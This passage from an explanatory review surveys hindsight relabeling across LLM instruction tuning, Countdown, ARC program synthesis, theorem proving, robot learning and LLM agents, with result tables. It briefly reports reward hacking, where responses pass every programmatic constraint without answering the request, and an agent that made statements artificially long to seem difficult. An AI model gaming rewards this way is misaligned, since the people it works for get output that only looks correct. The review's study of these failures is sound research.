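| Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FollowBench | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
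| Qwen3-4B, IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The full method beat both rewards on all seven tests for all three models. Averaged over the 21 combinations of model and test, relabeling and replaying random failures scored 2.7 points higher than the all-or-nothing reward, and selecting the failures carefully added another 1.3. Relabeling itself therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The same judge model scored the vaguer constraints in training and testing, which could inflate some of the results, but IFEval and IFBench use only code for scoring.

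Zhang and colleagues also gave the models three reasoning tests unrelated to the training. Six of the nine scores stayed level or rose, and three fell. The largest loss was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B dropped from 69.6% to 67.2%. The researchers do not consider any of the losses significant.

A more basic weakness is that the reward depends only on the constraints. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) finds that responses can satisfy every constraint a program checks and still fail to answer the request. Tests such as IFBench do not detect this, so a model can score high on them and still write a poor description of the coffee grinder.

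Deleting constraints can make the problem worse because it leaves fewer checks. Under the published formula, an answer that meets no constraints earns a reward of 1, because its hindsight instruction has nothing left to check. An irrelevant paragraph would then get full reward as a description of the coffee grinder. Constraints about content and coherence reduce this risk only if the answer meets them, since the relabeler deletes them otherwise.

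### Sums with a new target

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Suppose the numbers are 4, 6 and 25, each usable once, and the target is 126. One solution is 6 × (25 − 4). A model instead writes 25 × 6 = 150 and 150 − 4 = 146. Relabeling changes the target to 146, which makes the model's work a correct solution.

The new pair gives an example of correct arithmetic and matches a target with a calculation that reaches it. It doesn't show how to reach 126, but after training on many such pairs, a model may learn which kinds of calculation lead to which targets, as the network in the bit-flipping game learned to flip any bit that differs from the goal.

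The lesson changes if the steps themselves are wrong:

| The model's steps | New target | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 6 = 150, 150 − 4 = 146 | 146 | A correct solution |
| 25 × 6 = 140, 140 − 4 = 136 | 136, copied from the last line | That 25 × 6 is 140 |
| 25 × 6 = 140, 140 − 4 = 136 | 146, computed from the operations | To write steps that contradict the target |
| 25 × 6 = 150, 150 − 6 = 144 | 144 | To use the same number twice |

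Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the output, including those in incorrect steps. Rewarding the final answer has much the same effect, since it gives credit to all the earlier steps. Changing the target can therefore make the goal match the work, but any errors in the work remain. A relabeler for arithmetic has to check that each step is correct and that the attempt follows the rules of the puzzle, and discard any attempt that fails either check.

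It also has to deal with leftover remarks about the old target, such as "146 is too high". One way to avoid both issues is to discard the steps and keep only the new target as a practice problem. The model then tries to solve it from scratch, and a checker scores the attempt. This gives up the ready-made solution, but a target reached by legal operations is still known to be solvable.

The target in Countdown can be chosen freely, like the place where a robot should put a box, but the answer to a word problem is determined by its story. Suppose a shop has 12 grinders, sells 5 and receives 3 more, and a model adds the 5 instead of subtracting it and gets 20. Changing the expected answer to 20 would create a false example. The relabeler would have to change the story instead, so that the shop receives 5 grinders and then 3 more. It would need to understand and rewrite the problem, whereas a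 calculator is enough for Countdown.

### Programs that solve a different puzzle

If the output is a program, the computer can run it. *CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train a language model on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of colored-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some unstated change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The model reads the pairs and writes a program that should turn the first grid of each pair into the second.

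Suppose the change is to mirror each grid from left to right, but the model's program flips it from top to bottom. CodeIt runs the program on the first grids and stores the results in place of the intended second grids. The program now correctly solves a puzzle about flipping grids from top to bottom. A mistake like 25 × 6 = 140 cannot get into this pair, because the interpreter computes the results.

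The model, CodeT5+ with 220 million parameters, wrote programs in a small language designed for ARC. In each of 100 rounds, it produced up to 24 programs for each of 400 puzzles. CodeIt discarded programs that were invalid or too slow, relabeled the rest and trained on a sample of everything collected so far. Programs that solved more of a real puzzle's pairs were more likely to be sampled.

The table shows how many of the 400 puzzles each version solved. The first column counts only puzzles solved by programs from the model's latest round, and the second counts puzzles solved by any program found during training.

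| Version | Latest round | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| CodeIt | 49 | 59 |
| Without relabeling | 24 | 42 |
| Without priorities | 38 | 58 |
| Training on random variations of known programs, not the model's own | 13 | 45 |
| Without pretraining | 9 | 35 |

Without relabeling, the model trained only on programs that solved all of a real puzzle's pairs, and it stopped improving after about 30 rounds. It solved 42 puzzles. Butt and colleagues solved the same number by randomly altering known programs, without training a model.

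Removing the priorities barely changed the total number of puzzles solved over the whole run, but the model could solve fewer puzzles in its latest round. The researchers conclude that it forgot solutions it had found earlier. Most relabeled programs solve puzzles that nobody needs solved, so without priorities they crowd out the few that solve real ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept some of their data under the original goals because of the same concern.

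*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) extends this method to the general-purpose language Python and to models with 7 to 123 billion parameters. Its system, SOAR, makes 6,000 attempts at each puzzle. Half are new programs, and half are repairs of earlier ones, for which the model is shown where the program went wrong. Relabeling would give 2.4 million training pairs, too many for the researchers' computers, so they kept at most 50 per puzzle and tested several ways of choosing them. The table shows the results for a 14-billion-parameter model with 3,000 new programs per puzzle and no repairs.

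| Training pairs | Training puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only, no relabeling | 34.7% |
| 50 random programs, relabeled | 32.4% |
| The 50 best programs, relabeled | 34.3% |
| The 25 best and 25 worst programs, relabeled | 36.5% |

Training on randomly chosen relabeled programs improved the model, but less than training on correct programs alone. Relabeling beat correct programs only when the researchers combined the best attempts with the worst. They suggest that the best programs keep the training close to the real puzzles, while the worst add variety. The advantage was 1.8 points, or about seven puzzles out of 400. Some of that could be chance, since the paper reports the untrained model's score as 29.3% in one place and 29.7% in another.

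Relabeling also lets a model practice on test puzzles without knowing their answers, because the program it wrote produces the outputs for the new training pair. After four rounds on the training puzzles, two rounds of this practice let models solve another 3–5% of the test puzzles. The 7-billion-parameter model rose from 14.25% before any training to 36.25%, and a vote among five models reached 52%. Much of this improvement has other sources, since the final models also learned from successful repairs and from programs that other models had written.

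Repeatedly training a model on its own output tends to make that output more uniform. In SOAR, programs for solved puzzles became more alike with each round. For unsolved puzzles, variety fell after the first round and then stayed level. Pourcel and colleagues tentatively attribute this leveling off to relabeling, but still consider low variety a likely reason progress slowed.

### Proofs of a different theorem

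Like a failed program, a failed proof establishes something with each valid step. *Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to a prover that works by contradiction. The prover assumes that a conjecture is false, then combines known statements, called clauses, until it reaches a contradiction. A neural network estimates which clauses are likely to be useful. The network would normally learn from finished proofs, but there are none if every conjecture is too hard.

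Suppose the prover is given that Alice is Bob's parent, that Bob is Charlie's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent. It tries to prove that Bob is somebody's grandparent, which does not follow. In the attempt, it combines the rule about grandparents with the fact about Alice and derives that Alice is a grandparent of every child of Bob. This clause becomes a hindsight goal. The network learns that the rule and the fact about Alice were useful for reaching it, and that other clauses were not. The relabeled problem keeps the assumption that the original conjecture is false, because some derived clauses depend on it.

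A single attempt can produce thousands of clauses, and every one can serve as a goal. Large clauses vastly outnumber small ones, but small ones are probably more relevant because a contradiction corresponds to an empty clause, of size zero. The method therefore fixes the share of examples for each clause size s at

1 / ln(s + e) − 1 / ln(s + e + 1)

where e is about 2.718. Goals of size 1 get about 12% of the examples, and goals of size 100 get about 0.05%. Without this rule, large clauses would dominate the training data.

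The researchers tested the method on 1,116 conjectures from 20 areas. The basic prover, without a network, proved 490 of them. Adding a network that learned only from finished proofs raised the total to 753, and relabeling raised it to 949. Of the 196 proofs added by relabeling, 132 came from two sets of problems about fields, a type of algebraic structure, where the number of conjectures proved rose from 20 to 152 out of 278. Relabeling made little or no difference in areas where the basic prover already proved many conjectures.

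For comparison, the established prover E proved 935 conjectures with a one-hour limit and 972 with up to seven days for each. E guides its search with rules written by hand over decades. The learning prover started without those rules, but it used 1,000 parallel search processes for seven days in each area. It trained on the conjectures it was trying to prove, so the experiment does not measure how well it would do on new ones.

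Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, also remove the list of conjectures. Their agent, Minimo, starts with only the axioms of an area, makes up conjectures and tries to prove them. In arithmetic, it might propose that 2 + 1 = 0. The search fails but produces a proof that 2 + 1 = 3, and relabeling keeps this proof with 2 + 1 = 3 as its goal.

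The proof of the true statement trains the part of the model that searches for proofs, and the statement itself trains the part that proposes conjectures. Minimo measures each statement's difficulty by how improbable its proof is under the current policy, then learns to propose statements of a requested difficulty. At first the agent proves only 10–20% of its conjectures, but relabeling extracts hundreds of new true statements from each round of searches.

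Poesia and colleagues compared agents with and without relabeling in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory. In all three areas, the agents without relabeling ended up proposing only easy conjectures, while those with it kept proposing challenging ones as they improved. The agents with relabeling also got better at proving theorems they had not trained on, which came from a logic textbook and a game that teaches formal mathematics.

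### Trivial and artificial goals

A proof checker guarantees that a relabeled theorem is true, but not that it is worth proving. Searches in arithmetic keep proving that 0 = 0, just as a robot arm that never touches a box keeps getting the box's starting position as its relabeled goal. Minimo therefore stores only statements that it hasn't seen before. It also removes unnecessary proof steps, many of which the search took while pursuing a different goal, so that the model doesn't learn to include them.

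Filtering out repeats does not remove statements that are new but pointless. In group theory, Minimo's longest proof took nine steps to show that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the element that leaves others unchanged when multiplied with them, so both sides simply equal e. The agent was supposed to find difficult statements, and making statements longer was an easy way to do so.

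Poesia and colleagues trace this partly to the agent's inability to build on earlier results. It has to prove everything from the axioms, so the only difficult statements it can prove are complicated ones. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) addresses this by saving theorems that are both general and hard to prove again as lemmas, which later proofs can use in a single step. It trains a policy on relabeled proofs by goal-conditioned supervised learning. Requiring lemmas to be general should exclude many oddities like the one from group theory.

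Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat artificial complexity as a common problem for systems that generate their own theorems. They model theorems as points in a network that links those with similar meanings. If the network is well connected, a system that moves randomly from known theorems to their neighbors can grow the set of proved theorems exponentially. Most of the new theorems could still be pointless variations, so Chen and Li propose a measure of diversity and a way of generating conjectures that increases it. They analyze how to choose new conjectures, but a relabeler could apply a similar measure to the statements that failed searches happen to prove.

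Difficulty alone is a poor guide to what is worth keeping. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests this on a library of human-written mathematics in which some theorems are labeled notable. A prover with 32 attempts solved 8.2% of the notable theorems and 38.1% of randomly chosen ones, so notable theorems tend to be harder. But it solved only 17.5% of ordinary theorems from the same part of the library with statements of similar length. A filter that kept everything the prover failed to solve would therefore keep more than four fifths of these ordinary theorems along with the notable ones.

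## Describing in words what a robot or game agent did

A program can compute the result that an attempted sum or proof reached, but no fixed formula turns a camera image into a command such as "put the red cup on the shelf". Hindsight Experience Replay avoids this problem by using coordinates as goals. When the goals are sentences, something has to look at the attempt and write a sentence that matches what happened.

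A description in words makes a much better goal than the final image. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of telling a driving agent to avoid collisions. Countless camera images satisfy that goal, and most of what each one shows is irrelevant to it.

### A simulator that supplies the sentence

Chan and colleagues worked in simulated worlds, where a program they call a teacher can look up the type, color and position of every object. One of these worlds is a 3D room based on the game Doom, where an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches an object. If the command is "go to the green torch" and the agent reaches a blue pillar, the teacher picks a command that fits the blue pillar, and the agent stores the episode under that command with a reward of 1. The agent also stores a copy under a command for an object it did not reach, with a reward of 0, because the researchers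 found that training needs negative examples too.

In rooms with seven objects, an ordinary DQN agent followed 8% of commands, and an agent with a teacher followed 80%. Wording mattered most for two-part commands, such as "go to the red torch and go to the pillar". The best agent that read the words followed 97% of these. When the researchers replaced each command with an arbitrary code, the score was only 24%, because an agent can't use the code for one pair of objects to work out the code for another. The agent that read the words also followed 83% of two-part commands it had not seen in training. Each figure is an average of only two training runs.

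Describing undesirable outcomes also helped. In a grid with three colored goal squares and six lava squares, agents reached a goal about 63% of the time when the teacher described only desirable outcomes, and 80% when it also described walking into lava. The researchers suggest that by practicing reaching lava, an agent learns the steering it needs to reach a goal.

### A describer trained on the agent's own successes

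Most real settings have no program that can look up every object. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) therefore trains a second network to write the descriptions, using only the rewards that the agent already receives. If the agent earns a reward for "fetch a tiny light blue ball", that instruction must fit the final situation. The network trains on such pairs, learning to predict the instruction from the situation. When the agent fetches the wrong object, the network writes a new instruction for the failed episode.

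This method works only if the agent first succeeds sometimes by luck, because the environment confirms that a sentence is true only when the agent succeeds. Cideron and colleagues waited for 1,000 successes, after which the describer wrote about 20% of instructions entirely correctly. In their grid of ten objects, about one in ten early episodes that ended with an object was a success, so collecting 1,000 took roughly 10,000 such episodes. Learning to describe still takes fewer successes than learning to act, because naming what is there is easier than working out a sequence of moves.

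A wrong description records a false success in the agent's memory and might teach it to fetch a ball when asked for a key. To measure the harm, the researchers randomly changed some of the four attributes in each instruction from a perfect describer. With a 50% chance of error per attribute, only about 6% of instructions were entirely correct, yet the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect descriptions. Random errors probably do limited harm because they are spread across different wrong words, so "blue" still accompanies blue objects more often than any other color word does. Errors also mattered less in this task because fewer than two attributes were enough, on average, to identify the right object.

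The describer trains only on confirmed successes, so its errors do not enter its own training data, but they can still affect that data through the agent. Bad descriptions make the agent worse, so it succeeds less often and gives the describer fewer and less varied examples. In the experiment, this feedback loop helped the agent. The describer's accuracy rose to 78%, and the agent did nearly as well as one with a perfect describer, while plain DQN stayed at about 10% success. When episodes that ran out of time are excluded, real successes grew from 10% to 60% of the agent's memory, and relabeled failures shrank from 40% to 15%.

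The describer cannot write instructions such as "do not pick the red ball" or "pick the red ball or the blue key". A single final situation shows what the agent picked, but not which other choices would have been acceptable.

### Descriptions from pretrained models

A vision-language model has learned from internet data how words relate to images, so it can describe an attempt before the agent has ever succeeded. *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used one to add instructions to human demonstrations, which were already successes. Its method, DIAL, fine-tuned CLIP, a model that scores how well a sentence matches an image, on 2,800 demonstrations with human descriptions. CLIP then compared the first and last frames of 80,000 demonstrations with 18,719 candidate sentences. A robot trained with the added instructions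 followed 60.0% of new commands, up from 42.5%. Replacing words with synonyms, without looking at the images, lowered the score to 27.5%.

Using more labels sometimes lowered the robot's score. With ten sentences for every demonstration, 57% of the labels were accurate and the robot scored 35.0%. The best result came from keeping only the 38,516 labels with fairly high confidence, of which 69% were accurate. A stricter filter raised accuracy to 76% but left half as much data, and the robot scored 56.3%, three trials out of 80 short of the best result.

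The type of labeling error matters as well as the number. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) had a simulated agent lift about 10,000 objects at random, then asked the vision-language model Flamingo what it was holding. Giving Flamingo some example answers raised its accuracy from 55% to 77%, but lowered the success rate of the agent trained on its labels from 64% to 53%. Without examples, Flamingo's mistakes were mostly irrelevant phrases that never appeared in a command. With examples, it mistakenly gave one of the ten object names in use, often the name of something in the background. Such a label teaches the agent the wrong meaning of a word it will need. Discarding the half of these labels in which Flamingo was least confident raised the agent's success rate to 79%.

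The errors HIGhER tolerated were random, so this does not necessarily conflict with its results. A model that repeatedly mistakes the same background object for the target makes errors that do not cancel out.

### Relabeling failures while the robot practices

DIAL and Flamingo labeled a fixed collection of attempts. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (LfH) instead relabels a robot's failures during reinforcement learning. The robot runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a command and outputs movements. Training adds a few steps to GRPO:

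1. The robot attempts the same command eight times. Relabeling begins if the average reward is below 0.8, which means that at most six attempts succeeded.
2. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL receives the video of one randomly chosen failure and a list of the objects in the scene. It writes a command of under 20 words for what the robot did, or "Nothing" if the gripper touched no object.
3. The same model judges whether each of the eight attempts fulfills the new command. It gives 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if it is unsure.
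4. The policy trains on the attempts under both commands.

For example, the command might be "put the green container in the bowl", and the video might show the robot putting a roll of tape there. The hindsight instruction is then "put the tape in the bowl". Suppose three of the eight attempts do this and score 1, four do not and score 0, and one is unclear and scores 0.5. The average reward is 3.5 / 8 = 0.4375, so the three successes are 0.5625 above average and the four failures are 0.4375 below it. Under the original command all eight rewards were 0, so the model would have learned nothing from them. All the attempts need the same new command because GRPO compares their rewards with one another.

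As in Hindsight instruction Replay, the update has to correct for the switch from the original command g to the hindsight instruction g′. An exact correction multiplies one ratio for every step up to the current one. Over a long attempt this product collapses. Its median was about two in a trillion, and the largest 10% of the products carried 69% of the total weight. The researchers therefore use only the ratio for the current step, whose median was 0.94:

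ratio = π_new(a | o, g′) / π_old(a | o, g)

Here a is the action and o is what the robot observes. This ignores how the command influenced the robot's earlier movements, so it is slightly biased. In practice it worked much better than the exact correction, which did worse than GRPO without any relabeling. The full objective is

L = L_GRPO + λ · min(L_hindsight, c)

where λ sets the weight of the relabeled data and the cap c keeps a few noisy groups from dominating the update.

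### What the robot learned from its failures

One test used the command "close the microwave", which the starting model never carried out. With GRPO alone, the success rate stayed at zero. With relabeling, nearly 80% of the groups became usable. The new instructions included putting a mug in the microwave and opening its door. The success rate reached 60% after 60 training steps and eventually 94%. By then, the robot no longer went for the mug when told to close the microwave, despite having trained on mug instructions.

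The researchers then shuffled the hindsight instructions among the groups, so that the words no longer described the robot's movements, but left the attempts and rewards unchanged. Success fell from 94% to zero, which is strong evidence that the robot learned from the match between instruction and behavior.

The main comparison used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with familiar scenes but new commands. GRPO's performance leveled off after about 30 training steps, and LfH reached the same level in six. LfH also beat a method that rewards partial progress toward the original command, and it helped two other VLA models. Success rates can differ by less than this fivefold gap in training steps. After 20 steps on one group of ten tasks, LfH scored 29.1% and GRPO 22.8%. A version of HIR adapted to the same tasks scored only 1.5%, possibly because the adaptation did not suit robots.

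Several ablations rule out simpler explanations. Rephrasing the original command, having the vision-language model score attempts at that command, and assigning random rewards all helped little. Results also got worse when the researchers removed the list of objects or the option to answer "Nothing" or "unsure". Without "Nothing", an attempt where the robot only hovered could be mislabeled as a success. A vision-language model about an eighth of the size kept most of the benefit.

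On a physical robot arm, the starting model often grasped the tape whatever the command was. GRPO treats every such attempt as a failure. LfH instead gives it a label such as "pick up the tape", which teaches the robot what "tape" refers to and helps it tell the tape from the container. After 160 attempts at putting the green container in the bowl, success rose from zero to 56% with LfH and to 22% with GRPO. Each method had only one training run, so some of this difference may be luck.

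The relabeler still sometimes describes events that didn't happen. In one case it described a robot handling a wine bottle as pouring the contents into a bowl. Because the same model writes the instruction and scores the attempts, a mistake in the instruction could also carry over into the score. LfH helps little when the attempts all look alike. It saves robot time but uses more computing time, with relabeling taking about 155 seconds per training step on eight H100 processors.

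### How specific should the description be?

If a robot arm reaches out and pushes a cup to the left, even a perfectly accurate relabeler has to choose among many true descriptions of what it did.

| Description | Attempts that it fits | What the policy can learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| "Moved the arm" | Almost all | How the robot behaves on average |
| "Touched the cup" | All that reach the cup | To find the cup and make contact from any side |
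| "Pushed the cup left" | Few | Which side to push from, and in which direction |

Bayes' rule explains the first row. Imitation favors actions that make the description more likely to be true, so if a description is true of every attempt, imitation favors no action over another. An extremely precise description, such as "pushed the cup 43 millimeters to the left", may fit only one attempt, so it is useful only if the policy can generalize from it to similar descriptions.

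Descriptions also differ in which aspect of an attempt they mention. Sumers and colleagues labeled the same attempts twice, once by asking Flamingo what the object was and once by asking what color it was. An agent trained on the object labels lifted the object it was told to 83% of the time, and one trained on the color labels lifted an object of the right color 81% of the time. Both agents learned from the same movements, so the labels alone determined which skill each one learned.

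In *How to Instruct Your Robot*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four kinds of detailed description for human demonstrations: the motion, the layout of the scene, the pose of the arm, and the purpose of each step. No kind was best for every task. Describing the motion raised success at sliding a dishwasher rack from 38% to 75%, but the average over 17 kitchen tasks rose only from 44% to 46%. In a second set of tests, describing the scene helped most with picking up objects. Choosing the best kind of description for each kitchen task would have given an average of 52%, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose after seeing the results. A small model that wrote a suitable description for each task reached 49%.

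A detailed description can also turn a clumsy attempt into a correct example. If a robot takes a wrong turn on its way to the kitchen, its path is a poor demonstration of "go to the kitchen" but a good one of directions that include the detour. *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses this idea to train agents that follow directions through simulated buildings. A vision-language model describes the whole path, and the agent learns to repeat its own movements when given that description, while also learning from an expert's corrections. Success in unfamiliar buildings rose from 57.2% to 62.6%.

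Two safeguards contributed to that gain. The researchers showed the relabeler one set of human directions so that it would match their style and level of detail. They also gave less weight to descriptions that matched the images poorly. Giving every description full weight reduced success to 58.6%. On a second benchmark, where directions average about 120 words instead of 32, the gain was only one percentage point, probably because long, detailed descriptions are harder to get right.

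Studies of human demonstrations have had mixed results on whether training on detailed instructions is risky. In *FineVLA* (2026), policies trained only on detailed instructions completed 1.4 to 8.1 percentage points more simulated tasks than those trained only on statements of the goal. But *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (2026) reports that models trained on detailed instructions failed when they received coarse ones, while models trained on coarse instructions could also follow detailed ones. People usually give coarse commands, such as "tidy the room", so a relabeler that describes every movement could produce a robot that needs step-by-step guidance.

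Keeping several descriptions of the same attempt can avoid this choice. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) labels each demonstration at three levels: the whole task, such as making a fruit bowl; a subtask, such as moving the apple; and a single movement, such as a reach or a grasp. It also words each instruction in several ways. The lower levels are especially useful for failed attempts. If a robot drops the apple halfway, it has not made a fruit bowl or moved the apple into it, but "grasp the apple" still accurately describes part of what it did.

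## Relabeling the runs of language-model agents

A software agent that fails to complete its task has usually accomplished several smaller things along the way, just as a robot may grasp an apple before dropping it. What the agent did is easier to describe than a robot's movements, because websites, tools and text games return text describing the effect of each action. But an agent's run can be long, with detours and written reasoning that made sense only for the original instruction.

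Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL) relabels an agent's latest runs throughout training, using a known list of task types. Ding's AgentHER instead goes through a stored collection of failed runs once and writes a free-form request for each usable one.

### Every goal that a run achieves

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains HSL with a run from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It goes to the microwave, takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts the mug in the fridge. This doesn't complete the assigned task, but putting a mug in a fridge is a valid task in the same game.

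HSL repeats five steps during training:

1. Let the agent attempt 18 instructions from the training set.
2. Have a larger language model read each complete run and list every goal that the agent achieved. Discard the run if there are none.
3. For each goal, copy the run up to the step where the agent first achieved it, and attach the goal as the hindsight instruction.
4. Have the larger model mark each action in the copy as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
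5. Add the pairs to a queue that holds the latest 100, then train the agent on a sample from the queue together with expert demonstrations.

Successful runs are relabeled in the same way. An agent that puts two mugs in a cabinet has to put one there first, so its run supplies an example of putting away one mug and an example of putting away two. The relabeler doesn't need the game's reward, because it only has to read what happened.

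In the mug run, the visit to the microwave is a detour. HSL leaves such actions out of the loss:

L_relabeled = −(1/T) · Σ z_t · log π(a_t | h_t, g′), summed over the T steps

Here h_t is everything that the agent had seen and done before action a_t, g′ is the hindsight instruction, and z_t is 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one. The detour stays in the history that the model reads, but training does not make it more likely. The full objective adds the usual loss on expert demonstrations:

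L = 0.3 · L_relabeled + 0.7 · L_expert

Easy goals could still dominate the queue, since almost every chore involves putting something down. HSL therefore samples each pair in proportion to

w = (n / T)^0.8 · n

where n is the number of relevant actions. The first factor favors direct runs, and the second favors long tasks, which tend to be harder. Suppose the mug run has five actions, all relevant except the visit to the microwave. Its weight is 0.8^0.8 · 4, or about 3.3. A run of ten actions that are all relevant has a weight of 10, so HSL trains on it about three times as often. If the agent had taken 20 actions to put the mug away, with the same four relevant ones, the weight would be only 1.1.

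### The distance from an expert

Li and colleagues justify both adjustments with an upper limit on how far the agent is from an expert:

gap ≤ E + C · κ · √(H / 2) + C · δ

The gap is the average difference between the agent's and the expert's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. E measures how poorly the agent fits the expert's demonstrations, and H how poorly it fits the relabeled runs. The factor κ is larger when the relabeled runs rarely include situations that the expert visits, and δ measures how much the actions in those runs differ from the expert's. C is 2(T − 1) for tasks of up to T steps.

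Imitating relabeled runs helps if the runs reach the states an expert would reach and contain the actions an expert would take there. Sampling harder tasks more often should lower κ, and masking detours should lower δ. Collecting fresh runs as the agent improves should lower both.

However, the formula is too loose to predict performance. ALFWorld allows 40 steps, so C is 78, and the last term alone exceeds the largest possible gap once δ passes 1.3%. Li and colleagues also prove that if two agents fit the expert equally well, the one that fits the relabeled runs better has a smaller upper limit on its gap. A smaller limit does not guarantee a smaller gap, so the case for HSL depends on the experiments.

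### Chores, crafting and shopping

The agent was a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the relabeler was the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Besides ALFWorld, the researchers used PlanCraft, a set of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft, and WebShop, a simulated online store that gives partial credit for a purchase. They added HSL to fine-tuning on expert demonstrations and to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to prefer one recorded output over another, in this case the expert's demonstration over the agent's failed attempt.

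The table shows success rates in percent, except for WebShop, where it shows average scores out of 100. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages of three training runs, except in the last row.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Demonstrations and the agent's runs, labeled once (BAGEL) | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
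| Demonstrations and HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO and HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| The relabeler doing the tasks itself | 33.6 | 20.9 | 59.2 | 48.4 |

HSL helped most on ALFWorld, where a single run can achieve many goals. A WebShop run ends with one purchase, so it has only one goal to find. BAGEL, an earlier method, labels the agent's runs with the same large model as HSL but builds a fixed dataset before training. In new ALFWorld rooms, BAGEL's gain over training on demonstrations alone was more than half of HSL's, so refreshing the data and HSL's other additions account for the rest.

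The last row supports the idea that describing a run is easier than carrying out the task. When prompted to act, the 70-billion-parameter model completed only about a fifth of the chores in new rooms. Yet when the researchers checked 200 of its ALFWorld labels by hand, 180 were correct. But the labeling prompt made the job easier by listing the six types of chore, and the game's text confirmed the effect of each action.

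HSL also reduced the need for expert demonstrations. On ALFWorld, DPO with HSL succeeded 92.5% of the time in new rooms using 800 of the more than 3,200 demonstrations, while DPO alone reached 82.8% using all of them. The saving was smaller on WebShop, where DPO with HSL scored 65.5 using 1,000 of about 1,800 demonstrations, below the 69.5 that DPO alone reached with the full set. HSL did not save computing time, since relabeling took 62 of the 98 seconds in an average training step.

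### What happened without masking

Li and colleagues tested versions of HSL, each with one feature removed, on ALFWorld. These scores appear to come from single training runs, which would explain why some differ slightly from the averages above.

| Version | 800 demonstrations, familiar rooms | 800 demonstrations, new rooms | All demonstrations, familiar rooms | All demonstrations, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
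| No relabeling | 62.9 | 55.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 |
| Full HSL | 85.0 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| Without masking | 62.9 | 58.2 | 87.1 | 90.3 |
| Without weighted sampling | 82.1 | 80.0 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Only the last goal of failed runs | 79.3 | 67.9 | 75.7 | 70.2 |

With 800 demonstrations, removing the masks eliminated almost all the benefit of relabeling. An agent with little training often walks back and forth between the same places, and such a run is a poor example even when its hindsight instruction is correct. Masking mattered less for the agent with more demonstrations, which presumably wandered less.

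The method in the last row is closest to the usual form of hindsight relabeling. With all the demonstrations, it did worse than no relabeling. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent fails less often and so leaves fewer runs to relabel. That explains why the method stops helping, but not why it makes results worse. The reason may be that 30% of the objective then comes from a small, repetitive set of examples.

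Weighted sampling reduced the bias toward easy goals but did not remove it. Weighting can increase the influence of rare examples but can't supply examples of things the agent never does. Putting one object somewhere was the most common goal in the relabeled data, appearing about twice as often as putting two objects there, although the original demonstrations contained similar numbers of each. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because an agent rarely picks something up and then switches on a lamp by accident. With 800 demonstrations, the agent learned to put single objects away perfectly but succeeded at only 55% of the lamp tasks.

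Some labels also named tasks the agent had not finished. In one run, the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge but never put it inside, and the relabeler wrote "put a cool tomato in fridge". Training on that pair teaches the agent to stop one step too early.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a relabeler won't always have a known list of goals. In an open environment, it has to determine what counts as an achievement, and some achievements may be useless or even harmful. The researchers suggest comparing each hindsight goal with what users actually ask for, and using a separate safety model to filter out malicious goals.

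### AgentHER's four stages

AgentHER has no list of goals to choose from. Ding divides the work into four stages:

1. **Classify the failure.** A set of keyword rules or a language model assigns one of six types: incomplete work, a violated constraint, a wrong result, a tool error, invented facts, or work on the wrong topic. It also gives the run a weight between 0 and 1. AgentHER discards runs below 0.3, which contain major faults such as contradictory reasoning, and those with nothing useful to recover.
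2. **Extract the outcome.** A language model lists what the agent found or did, using only facts that appear in the observations.
3. **Write and check a request.** GPT-4o-mini turns the list into a natural request of similar complexity to the original, without referring to it. Qwen2.5-72B then reads the whole run and judges whether it satisfies the new request. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to three times in all.
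4. **Package the data.** A program converts each accepted pair into examples for supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

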